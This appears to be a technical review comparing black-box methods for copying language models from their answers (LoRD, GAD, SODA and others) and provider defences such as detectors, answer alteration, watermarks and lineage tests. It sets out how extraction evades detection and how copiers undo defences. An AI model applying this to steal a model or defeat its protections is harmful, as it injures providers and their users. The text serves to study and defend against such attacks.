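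On four of the last five tasks, plain likelihood training brought the copy to within about a point of the victim, so LoRD had little room to do better. On the other, CNN/Daily Mail, neither method taught the copy to summarise news articles. After training, Rouge-L recall was still about 79% and precision about 11%, so the copies were probably writing far more text than a summary needs.

Plain likelihood training produces most of the improvement even where LoRD does better. On PIQA, likelihood training raised accuracy by 13.8 points and LoRD raised it by 16.3. If the published spreads are standard deviations, LoRD's extra 2.5 points are about two and a half times their standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with five runs. On German, likelihood training raised BLEU-4 by 17.2 points out of 100 and LoRD raised it by 17.8.

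Liang and colleagues also tried distillation from the victim's token probabilities. It scored 0.759 on PIQA, no better than likelihood training. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 0.463, ahead of the victim itself (0.414), LoRD (0.408) and likelihood training (0.381).

The TruthfulQA scores are probably not a good measure of truthfulness. For every model, the published precision is 0.500 and the recall is half the accuracy. With two options per question and scores averaged over the two labels, this pattern arises when the correct option has the same label in every question. Accuracy is then how often a model picks that label, so a bias toward one position could decide the ranking. Likelihood training's accuracy also had a spread of 0.17 across runs, about twice the gap between its accuracy and distillation's, and six times the gap between its accuracy and LoRD's.

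### Safer answers

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a copy learns the victim model's safety behavior. They trained copies on two safety datasets and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic or insulting, so lower scores are better.

| | Before training | Plain likelihood | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety, toxicity | 14.20 | 8.31 | 6.45 |
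| DiaSafety, insult | 7.94 | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| DiaSafety, profanity | 8.35 | 4.31 | 3.56 |
| DiaSafety, severe toxicity | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| DiaSafety, threat | 2.29 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| SafeRLHF, toxicity | 7.92 | 4.87 | 3.55 |
| SafeRLHF, insult | 2.71 | 1.98 | 1.15 |
| SafeRLHF, profanity | 2.80 | 1.66 | 2.84 |
| SafeRLHF, severe toxicity | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| SafeRLHF, threat | 1.49 | 1.02 | 0.79 |

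LoRD does better than likelihood training on eight of the ten measures. On the other two, profanity and severe toxicity on SafeRLHF, it does slightly worse than no training. The comparison has no scores for the victim model, so it shows that the copies became less offensive but not how closely they followed the victim. It also doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, which matters for differences as small as those in severe toxicity.

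### The 87% saving

The claim that LoRD needs 87% fewer queries comes only from tests on PIQA. Liang and colleagues started with 4 queries and added more until accuracy stopped rising. LoRD levelled off much earlier than likelihood training and was usually more accurate with the same number of queries. A reduction of this size would mean needing about 64 queries instead of 512.

The point at which a noisy curve levels off is partly a matter of judgement. A firmer measure would be the number of queries each method needs to reach the same accuracy. PIQA questions have only two possible answers, so the result may not apply to tasks where the copy must write long answers. No similar saving was reported for translation, even though LoRD was tested more widely on it.

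### GAD and SODA with about 200,000 answers

Ye and colleagues gave GAD a far larger budget, about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. They measured the copies by GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o rated each of the copy's answers and a reference answer of its own from 1 to 10. If these ratings are $S$ and $R$, the score for the prompt is

$$100\cdot\frac{S}{S+R}.$$

On the LMSYS prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after plain likelihood training and 50.8 after GAD. If the reference answer earned 8 out of 10, these scores would correspond to ratings of about 7.6, 7.7 and 8.3, so GAD's 1.6-point lead over plain likelihood training would be about half a point out of ten.

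For SODA, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the same victim, prompts and judge, and four of the five copies. In the table, "other" is the average score on the Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna prompts, which were not used in training. The victim scored 51.7 on LMSYS and 49.8 on "other".

| Copy | Prompts | Before training | Plain likelihood | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | LMSYS | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
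| Qwen2.5, 3B | Other | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | LMSYS | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Other | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | LMSYS | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Other | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 | – |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | LMSYS | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | Other | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | LMSYS | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |
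| Llama-3.1, 8B | Other | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 | 51.1 |

GAD beat plain likelihood training in all 20 combinations of copy and prompt set. Its lead was larger on the unfamiliar prompts, mostly because likelihood training helped so little there. It left the 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy's average score unchanged and lowered the 14-billion-parameter copy's.

Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o. For three of the models, they compared GAD's answers with those of the untrained copy and the plain likelihood copy. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case. GAD's lead was less consistent with a weaker victim. When Ye and colleagues copied Qwen2.5-14B into the two Llama models, GAD's average lead over likelihood training was 1.1 points for the larger copy and 0.2 for the smaller one.

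Ma and colleagues at Meta re-ran the comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy, GAD's average lead fell from about 1.7 points in the original study to 0.5 and 0.1 with two Qwen judges, but was 1.9 with a Gemma judge. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama copy, the lead was 1.1 to 2.4 points, no smaller than in the original study.

SODA's lead over likelihood training averages 2.25 points across its 16 combinations, compared with 1.4 for GAD. SODA scored at least as high as GAD in all of them except Qwen2.5-3B on Dolly. But Chen, Wang and colleagues ran only SODA and took the other scores from Ye and colleagues' paper. They generated SODA's answers with greedy decoding, whereas Ye and colleagues sampled theirs at temperature 0.8. They also had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the scores. Some of SODA's lead could come from these differences in testing.

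The published likelihood score comes from a different model than SODA's own warm-up copy. Both were trained for three passes over the data at the same peak learning rate, but SODA's warm-up used batches of 32 prompts instead of 256, so it made about eight times as many updates. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not report how the warmed-up copy scored before the DPO stage, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the contrast. Their experiment with different sources of negatives avoids this problem because it changed only the negatives, but it compares one contrast with another, not with plain likelihood training.

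### The matched benchmark

Liu and colleagues copied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 queries. Their prompt pool was 80% ordinary user requests from LMSYS, and the rest came from eleven public datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. They measured accuracy on six tests and fidelity on 3,000 other prompts from the same pool. Fidelity is a rescaled BERTScore, on which unrelated texts score roughly 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same response, so lower is better.

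| | Plain likelihood | SODA | LoRD | GAD | Model Leeching | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 51.88 | 51.96 | 49.23 | 48.38 | 55.97 | 50.26 |
| Everyday events (HellaSwag) | 72.20 | 72.09 | 66.37 | 70.80 | 72.18 | 66.82 |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 58.64 | 58.47 | 46.40 | 35.10 | 63.35 | 58.52 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 31.82 | 32.19 | 33.41 | 26.19 | 31.95 | 33.90 |
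| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 67.25 | 66.93 | 64.56 | 68.27 | 65.35 | 61.01 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 84.84 | 85.06 | 84.46 | 86.05 | 77.48 | 84.08 |
| **Average accuracy (%)** | 61.10 | 61.12 | 57.41 | 55.80 | 61.05 | 59.10 |
| **Fidelity** | 0.337 | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.073 | 0.349 |
| **Repetition** | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.563 | 0.055 | 0.119 |

SODA's copy performs almost the same on these measures as the copy from plain likelihood training. The largest test difference, on TruthfulQA, amounts to 3 questions out of 817.

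For the other two contrastive methods, MMLU alone accounts for more than half of LoRD's deficit against likelihood training and about three quarters of GAD's. On the other five tests, likelihood training averages 61.6%, GAD 59.9% and LoRD 59.6%. GAD scores 35.1% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

However, GAD's copy scored highest on GSM8K, so it had not lost its ability to reason. GSM8K is the only one of the six tests that requires the copy to write out a solution. On the other five, Liu and colleagues check which listed option the copy assigns the highest probability to, and GAD's training may have disturbed those probabilities more than the copy's knowledge. But the copy also wrote badly, and more than half of its four-word sequences on the open-ended prompts were repeats.

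Liu and colleagues don't report scores for the victim or the untrained copy, so the table doesn't show how much the copy could have improved or whether any method improved it. They also trained each copy only once. The standard error of each average accuracy is about half a point, much smaller than LoRD's deficit of 3.7 points or GAD's of 5.3, but it reflects only the limited number of test questions, not variation between training runs.

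That variation may be substantial. For another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a second plain likelihood copy with the same two models and the same number of queries. It scored 58.29% on accuracy and 0.374 on fidelity, compared with 61.10% and 0.337 for the first. They don't explain either difference. The 2.81-point gap in accuracy is three quarters as large as LoRD's deficit. If it is due to chance, LoRD's ranking below likelihood training on this benchmark is much less reliable than it appears from the table.

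### From 100 queries to 10,000

Liu and colleagues varied the query budget for four of the six methods but not for LoRD or GAD:

| Measure | Queries | Plain likelihood | SODA | Model Leeching | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 60.70 | 60.86 | 61.68 | 59.88 |
| Accuracy (%) | 1,000 | 61.10 | 61.12 | 61.05 | 59.10 |
| Accuracy (%) | 10,000 | 60.54 | 61.44 | 56.30 | 57.69 |
| Fidelity | 100 | 0.343 | 0.344 | 0.337 | 0.350 |
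| Fidelity | 1,000 | 0.337 | 0.338 | 0.073 | 0.349 |
| Fidelity | 10,000 | 0.139 | 0.159 | −0.009 | 0.350 |
| Repetition | 100 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Repetition | 1,000 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.119 |
| Repetition | 10,000 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The untrained copy's scores are missing, but the results of plain likelihood training at 100 queries are a rough substitute. This training made one pass over the data in batches of 32, so with 100 queries it updated the copy only about three times, at a low learning rate, and hardly changed it. The copy's accuracy of 60.70% and fidelity of 0.343 are therefore probably close to where every method started.

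If so, 1,000 queries of plain likelihood training improved accuracy by less than half a point and didn't improve fidelity. The benchmark then mostly measures how much each method damages a model that was already good at these tests, rather than how much ability the method can transfer. LoRD and GAD changed the copy more than likelihood training did, and their changes made it worse.

SODA's lead in accuracy over plain likelihood training was 0.2 points with 100 queries, almost zero with 1,000 and 0.9 points with 10,000. With 10,000 queries, it also had slightly higher fidelity and less repetition. Contrasting better and worse responses may need thousands of pairs to have a visible effect, but each budget was run only once, so the 0.9-point lead could also be chance.

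With 10,000 queries, plain likelihood training had ten times as many of the victim's answers, but the copy unexpectedly became much less like the victim, even though the prompts were of the same kinds as those in the fidelity test. Its repetition rate rose from 12% to 46%, so it may have learned to run on instead of stopping. One possible cause is a fault in how the answers were prepared for training. Longer training alone is a less likely cause, because QEDKS trained for two passes at ten times the learning rate and kept its fidelity. SODA starts from the plain likelihood copy at each budget, so it probably has the same problem, and its lead at 10,000 queries is over a copy that had already lost fidelity.

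### Why the results disagree

#### How long the methods trained

Liu and colleagues' benchmark ran LoRD for one period, compared with 512 in the original experiments by Liang and colleagues. On PIQA, the benchmark used 1,000 training pairs from 1,000 prompts, while the original experiments used about 33,000 pairs from 64 prompts. LoRD depends on repeated periods because it labels responses by how their probabilities have changed since the previous period, and it can do very little of this in a single period. The benchmark also set the threshold for the change in log-probability to 0.1 instead of −0.1. At that setting, the victim's answer replaces the copy's own response as the positive example unless the copy's response has become at least about 10% more probable, so LoRD's most unusual component was rarely used.

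LoRD did worse than likelihood training in the benchmark. Its lack of a warm-up can't explain this, because it had no separate warm-up in the original study either.

In the benchmark, GAD trained on 1,000 prompts instead of about 200,000. It still made many updates, but they were much noisier because each used one prompt per processor, whereas Ye and colleagues averaged over 256 prompts. The discriminator also had only ten warm-up steps, and Ye and colleagues had found that without any warm-up, GAD does slightly worse than likelihood training. Liu and colleagues kept the last version of each copy, while Ye and colleagues kept the version with the best GPT-4o score and an acceptable response length. A copy that repeated itself as much as the benchmark's GAD copy might not have passed that selection.

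SODA's DPO stage in the benchmark had about 31 updates. The original would have had about 6,000 if it used the same batch size as in its warm-up. Liu and colleagues also took the negatives from the copy after likelihood training rather than before it. This probably mattered little, since likelihood training had barely changed the copy by then. The short DPO stage is enough to explain the tie.

#### How good the copy was at the start

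Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from the same family as the victim and was already instruction-tuned (trained to answer requests), so a copier has less to teach it. Liang and colleagues' copy had far more to learn, since its accuracy on PIQA started 20.6 points below the victim's.

This could explain LoRD's different results, but it explains the GAD and SODA results less well. Experiments with both methods also started from instruction-tuned copies and still showed gains. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen copy began within two points of its victim on LMSYS, and GAD raised its score by 2.1 points.

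The benchmark contains one comparison in which the copy had no instruction tuning. For their experiments on defences, Liu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to copy Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, again with 1,000 queries. Without any defence, plain likelihood training gave an accuracy of 57.62% and a fidelity of −0.019, and SODA gave 57.68% and 0.043. SODA's lead in fidelity was 0.062, compared with 0.001 for the instruction-tuned Llama copy. This suggests that contrasting better and worse responses helps more when the copy has more to learn, but the model family also changed. Both Qwen copies resembled the victim very little.

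*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a third study, found that GAD can also struggle when the copy starts too far behind the teacher. GAD gained less than the other methods that train on the copy's own responses, though those methods also received scores or token probabilities from the teacher for those responses. The proposed explanation is that in mathematics without a long reasoning stage, the discriminator tells the two models apart so easily that its scores stop distinguishing better responses from worse ones. This explanation is less plausible for Liu and colleagues' GAD copy, which probably started out fairly similar to its victim.

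#### Whether the prompts matched the tests

Liang and colleagues trained each copy on prompts from one task and tested it on the same task. In the benchmark, about 25 of every 1,000 prompts came from MMLU's training questions, 20 from GSM8K's, 7 or 8 from ARC-Challenge's and none from TruthfulQA. The copy mostly learned from the victim how to answer ordinary chat requests, which the accuracy tests mostly don't measure. The GPT-4o scores do measure this, which favours studies like those of Ye and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues.

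#### What the scores measure

The studies variously measure text similarity, accuracy and a judge model's assessments, and even two similarity scores can mean different things. Liang and colleagues compare the copy's output with a reference answer from the dataset, so a high score indicates capability, whereas the benchmark compares it with the victim's answer, so a high score indicates fidelity.

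The same two copies can rank differently depending on the measure. Ye and colleagues counted how many short word sequences their 14-billion-parameter copies shared with GPT-5-Chat, the victim. The plain likelihood copy shared more than the GAD copy, but GPT-4o gave it lower scores. The likelihood copy also matched the victim's length much better, averaging 319 tokens on the LMSYS prompts compared with 439 for GAD and 329 for the victim. Ye and colleagues regard the overlap as overfitting to local patterns, but matching the victim's wording and length is part of the goal for a copier who wants fidelity.

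The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the results. ORPO-Distill also beat likelihood training on accuracy, although it used an answer key to make its pairs. The benchmark's GAD copy repeated itself so heavily that no sensible measure would favour it.

### Which explanations the data can separate

Ye and colleagues scored the same copies in two ways and got opposite rankings, which is the clearest evidence that the ranking depends on the measure. SODA probably tied with likelihood training because 31 updates could hardly have changed the copy.

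The effect of the query budget is harder to isolate. In the benchmark, more queries also meant more updates, so SODA's larger lead at 10,000 queries could come from either. LoRD and GAD have results for only one budget. Evidence from distillation with token probabilities suggests that a larger budget should help likelihood training catch up. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compared plain fine-tuning with GKD, which trains a student on the teacher's token probabilities. GKD showed clear gains with little data, especially for students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The gains shrank as the data grew, and with 939,000 examples plain fine-tuning matched or slightly beat GKD for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

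LoRD's results fit that pattern, since its successes came with 16 to 64 queries, but GAD still beat likelihood training with about 200,000 answers. However, GKD receives much more information per answer than a copier that sees only text, so its results are only a rough guide to LoRD or GAD.

The benchmark changed LoRD's number of periods, threshold, prompts and starting model all at once, so it is unclear from the existing results which change mattered. Running LoRD for 512 periods on the benchmark's own prompts would test the effect of the number of periods. An equivalent test of GAD would keep the 1,000 prompts but use larger batches and a longer warm-up for the discriminator. Both tests would need several random seeds and a score for the untrained copy.

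## What the ranking objective changes for defenders

A provider can inspect the prompts it receives, alter the answers it sends, or query a model it suspects is a copy. It can't see the training, which happens on the copier's own hardware. Switching from plain likelihood training to a contrastive objective therefore matters to the provider only if it changes the prompts or the resulting copy.

### Detecting extraction from the prompts

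LoRD, SODA and GAD don't require unusual queries. Each needs one ordinary answer per prompt from the target model, and the copy generates all the other responses locally. A detector that uses only prompts can't distinguish a copier using SODA from one using likelihood training if both send the same prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested three such detectors. Each turns prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and judges them in batches of 50. MMD measures how far a batch's distribution is from that of normal traffic, PRADA looks for unusual distances between prompts, and SEAT looks for pairs that are suspiciously alike. Liu and colleagues calibrated the detectors on 800 benign prompts, aiming for about 5% false alarms, and then tested them on 200 others. The table gives the number of batches that each detector flagged:

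| Detector | Prompts from the fixed pool | QEDKS prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

Likelihood training, LoRD, SODA and GAD all draw on the fixed pool, so the near-total failure to detect the pool's prompts applies to all four. Four-fifths of those prompts are real user requests, so they look like normal traffic. QEDKS generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, which makes them more similar to each other than ordinary users' prompts are.

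The benign test set is too small to show how often MMD and SEAT raise false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all benign batches would still flag none of four about 6% of the time. Even the intended false alarm rate of 5% could be impractical. If one batch in a thousand came from a copier, a detector that caught every such batch would still raise about 50 false alarms for each correct alarm.

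LoRD's prompts are no different from those of earlier methods, so Liang and colleagues suggest query detection as a defence, though they add that the provider would have to store every customer's prompts and that false alarms would hurt honest users. The benchmark shows that detectors miss earlier methods too when the prompts are ordinary. LoRD used 16 prompts for translation, too few to fill one of the benchmark's batches. GAD and SODA used about 200,000 answers, so traffic volume and account data are more likely to expose them than the wording of any prompt.

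Asking the victim to grade or compare responses leaves a trace, because the same instruction recurs across queries, each time with candidate responses attached. None of the six methods in the benchmark sends such requests, so the detection rate for them is unknown, but they should be at least as repetitive as QEDKS's templates. Intent is harder to determine, because researchers and developers routinely pay for a model's judgments of other models' answers, as Ye and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o score GAD's copies, and their requests look much the same as a copier's.

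### Altering the answers

Some providers may prefer to send answers that serve a reader well but make poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, give the provider a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown copy. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on a task that the provider wants to protect. If the proxy took one likelihood step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $y_j$, its loss would change by about

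$$\Delta(y_j)\approx\eta\left\langle\nabla_\theta\ell,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})\right\rangle.$$

A positive value means that learning the token would make the proxy worse. The victim then samples its next token from

$$\tilde\tau(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})\;\propto\;\tau(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})\,e^{\lambda\Delta(y_j)},$$

which favours tokens that are both plausible and harmful to learn. Computing a gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead run the proxy twice per position, once as it is and once with its parameters nudged in the direction that raises $\ell$, and compare the two sets of log-probabilities.

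The alteration also makes the victim less accurate. In one experiment, the victim still scored 70% when training on its answers made the copy worse. Raising the sampling temperature enough to have the same effect on the copy reduced the victim's score to 20%.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the alteration into the victim itself. They retrain only its last layer, which turns the internal state into token probabilities, on the loss

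$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\tau\,\|\,P_{\text{proxy}}\right].$$

The first term keeps the answers correct, and the second pushes the victim's probabilities away from the proxy's in the reasoning before the final answer only. Li and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the second term, although they describe the divergence as a quantity to maximise. With their default $\lambda$, the victim's accuracy changed by at most 2.4 points on four tests, while the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Gemma copy fell by 20 to 39 points. With a $\lambda$ about three times larger, both victim and copy became almost useless. The altered answers typically contained more expressions of doubt and needless checking, and one mixed languages and made no sense until its correct final line.

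A third approach has another language model rewrite the victim's reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, searched for the rewriting instruction that did the most damage to a set of proxy copies. The best instruction kept the real copies' scores below 20% on two mathematics tests. It also raised the victim's accuracy, by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other, because the rewriter corrected mistakes. But the rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the victim had 7 billion, so a provider whose victim is already its best model could not expect the same accuracy gain.

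### Why a contrastive objective may respond differently

Antidistillation sampling assumes that the copy takes likelihood steps. In a DPO step, the copy's loss on the protected task changes by about

$$\eta\beta w\left[\left\langle\nabla_\theta\ell,\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right\rangle-\left\langle\nabla_\theta\ell,\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right\rangle\right],$$

where $w$ is the sigmoid weight. If the victim's answer is the positive, the provider can make the first product large, but the second depends on a response that the copy wrote by itself. When that response is poor, lowering its probability improves the copy and offsets some of the damage. When it is good, lowering its probability adds to the damage.

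Over a whole training run, the contrast could make the alteration more harmful. Pairing the victim's answers with the copy's own trains the copy toward whatever distinguishes the two, including any deliberate alteration. Suppose 30% of the altered answers contain a pointless detour, compared with 3% of the copy's. Likelihood training would bring the copy to 30%. If DPO used the untouched copy as both the reference model and the source of negatives, training to the optimum would also bring the copy to 30% with $\beta=1$, but to 86% with $\beta=0.5$.

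A copy trained with LoRD should learn less of the alteration, since LoRD mostly reinforces responses that the copy wrote. The altered answers still enter through LoRD's regularisation term and influence which responses it treats as better. After GAD's warm-up, the copy can learn a detour only if it sometimes writes one and the discriminator rewards it.

### Altered answers in the benchmark

Liu and colleagues tried all three defences on copies of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using 1,000 queries. The table gives the copies' average accuracy in per cent:

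| Copy | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |

On average, the defences lowered the accuracy of the likelihood copy by 0.75 points and that of the SODA copy by 0.07. SODA's fidelity stayed between 0.037 and 0.043. Liu and colleagues suggest that turning answers into preference pairs can weaken or repurpose alterations designed to counter another kind of training.

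The figures are too close together to support that explanation. Each comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about half a point. A defence also had little learning to disrupt, since 1,000 queries probably changed these copies only slightly. QEDKS trained its copy much more heavily, and that copy had the only large loss, 3.5 points under antidistillation sampling. How heavily a copy is trained on the answers may matter more here than whether the training contrasts them with other answers.

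### Other tests of defences from 2026

SODA's three results are the only direct evidence about contrastive training in these studies. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates defences against a copier who sends each prompt once and fine-tunes on the unfiltered answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that earlier work usually used the same simple copier as its baseline. Ma and colleagues also tested copiers who paraphrased the rewritten reasoning or gave more weight to its informative steps, but both did worse than copiers who simply fine-tuned on it. Ma and colleagues leave other kinds of distillation to future work.

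In two other studies, more capable copiers recovered much of what they had lost to the defences. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the copier weight more heavily the answers that helped it most. Against the strongest defences, this raised the copy's accuracy by roughly 50% over ordinary training on the same answers. The copier still used a likelihood loss, but in effect it ranked the victim's answers by usefulness. Allouah and colleagues also derive the provider's best reply, which is to make each answer less likely the more useful it is for training. Their formula works with any measure of usefulness, so a provider could design a measure for contrastive training, though it would have to guess which negatives the copier uses.

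Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained small copies on answers altered by antidistillation sampling and then gave them reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The defence looked effective before the reinforcement learning, but afterwards the copies trained on mildly or moderately altered answers performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest alteration had a lasting effect, and it reduced the victim's own performance by 86%.

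The reinforcement learning used GRPO, as GAD does, so the copy again learned from comparisons among its own responses. But its rewards came from checking whether the final answers were correct. GAD's rewards come from a discriminator trained on the victim's answers, so altering those answers would distort the rewards too. The result therefore shows that a copier can undo the damage if it has feedback that doesn't depend on the victim's answers, but not that comparing responses would be enough without such feedback.

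### Marking the answers

A provider may settle for proving afterwards that someone trained on its answers. The usual tool is a statistical watermark. At each position, the victim model uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly favours green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 unmarked tokens should contain about 100 green ones. By chance, only about one in 90,000 such texts would contain 130 or more.

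Likelihood training can pass the watermark on to the copy because it raises the probability of the victim's tokens, which are green more often than chance. The copy's preference for green tokens is usually weaker, but the provider can pool many responses to detect it. A copy that chose green tokens 55% of the time would be hard to identify from 200 tokens and easy to identify from 10,000.

Training a copy partly on its own text may weaken the watermark it picks up from the victim. Most of LoRD's positive responses come from the copy, which generates them without the watermark's key. Liang and colleagues found that LoRD's copies generally showed weaker traces of the victim's watermark than copies made by likelihood training. They tested only one watermark, and they used an open-weight victim because they couldn't control how a commercial model picks its tokens.

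The same reasoning gives the opposite prediction for SODA. Only its positives carry the mark, so training should reinforce the preference for green tokens along with the other differences between positives and negatives. Whether the copy learns the mark depends on whether the positives come from the victim or from the copy, and contrastive methods can use either.

Many marks barely survive even plain likelihood training. Ma and colleagues looked for a green-list watermark in three copies, using up to 20 test prompts per attempt. They never found it in two Llama copies, and found it in 88% of attempts with a Qwen copy. Their own mark is an association between two arbitrary terms, which the rewriter plants in 10% of the answers. The provider later mentions the first term to a suspect model and checks whether it responds with the second. With 20 prompts, this identified each of the three copies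 at least 99% of the time, with at most 2% false alarms. The mark also survived a distillation method that removes statistical marks by relying more on the student's own text. Nobody has reported testing it against LoRD or SODA.

Liu and colleagues tested three marks on the benchmark's copies. One was the fingerprint that Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed to survive fine-tuning by using a proxy to choose the tokens that would be easiest to detect in a trained copy. It left no trace in the likelihood and SODA copies and no meaningful one in the QEDKS copy. Another, GINSEW, hides a periodic signal in the token probabilities, and its measured strength was practically zero everywhere. The third, Radioactivity, is a green-list watermark. Its test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing so many green tokens in a model that never met the mark:

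| Copy | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The SODA copy looked more suspicious when its training data contained no watermark than when it did. The test's p-value made the QEDKS copy look certain to carry the watermark in both cases, so a provider that trusted it would have wrongly concluded that the copy trained on unmarked data was watermarked. Repeated phrases may be the cause, if the test counts each repetition as new evidence. The likelihood copy shows no clear sign of the watermark, so the benchmark can't show whether SODA would have strengthened or weakened the watermark.

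Liu and colleagues also tested copiers who reword the marked answers before training. Rewording lowered the copies' fidelity from 0.33–0.38 to 0.17 or less, so trying to remove a mark this way can also remove much of the fidelity the copier wanted.

### Questioning a finished copy

Lineage testing needs no mark. The provider asks the suspect model and the victim the same questions and measures how often they agree. Liu and colleagues used a method called DuFFin with 508 multiple-choice questions, on three copies and four models that had not trained on the victim's answers:

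| Model | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (control) | 0.705 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (control) | 0.547 |
| QEDKS copy | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (control) | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained copy (control) | 0.278 |
| SODA copy | 0.254 |
| Plain likelihood copy | 0.252 |

The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen control. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Here the copy scores higher in only 2 of the 12 copy-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.167. With so few models, random scores would give an AUC this low or lower about 11% of the time.

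The controls were a severe test because three of the four come from the victim's own developer. Two of those three are instruction-tuned like the victim, which probably makes them answer multiple-choice questions similarly. Agreement also reflects competence, since two good models agree whenever both are right. A shared mistake, such as ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and its copy both naming Stark Industries, is better evidence of copying. The choice of objective hardly mattered in this test, since the SODA and likelihood copies differ by one question out of 508. Both agree with the victim slightly less than the untrained model does.

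### What a provider can withhold

Withholding token probabilities blocks methods such as DistiLLM-2, which need them to judge the copy's responses. It does nothing against LoRD, SODA or GAD, which work from text alone. Honest customers also lose a way to see how confident the model is in each word. Savani and colleagues count such restrictions among the harms of distillation because they affect everyone who uses the model.

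A provider could also return only one answer per prompt, or the same answer every time. This would limit the copy's fidelity by hiding how much the victim's answers vary, and it would block the repeated sampling that helped ORPO-Distill. It would have little effect on the other contrastive methods, which store a single answer per prompt. Customers who compare several drafts or take a majority vote among several solutions would lose a useful feature.

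Restricting grading is better suited to stopping copiers who want to reproduce a model's verdicts. JudgeStealer's copy agreed with GPT-5.4 much more often when the scores came with written reasons, so returning only the scores would slow the copying. But honest customers also need the reasons to check a grade or improve their work.

Defenders of reasoning models mainly hide the full reasoning or replace it with a summary. Allouah and colleagues found that copies still gained some ability from commercial models' summaries. Javaheri and colleagues report that summaries and final answers can be about as useful to a copier as the full reasoning if the copy is then trained with reinforcement learning.

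Altering the reasoning instead has its own drawbacks. Allouah and colleagues estimate that the strongest existing defence makes generation take about 2.9 times as long, and their faster alternative about 1.6 times. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that a defended model can keep its final answers correct while its reasoning becomes unnatural and less useful to readers. Leaving information out of the answer itself would be harder for a copier to overcome, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that a proof with missing steps is of little use to either a mathematician or a copier.
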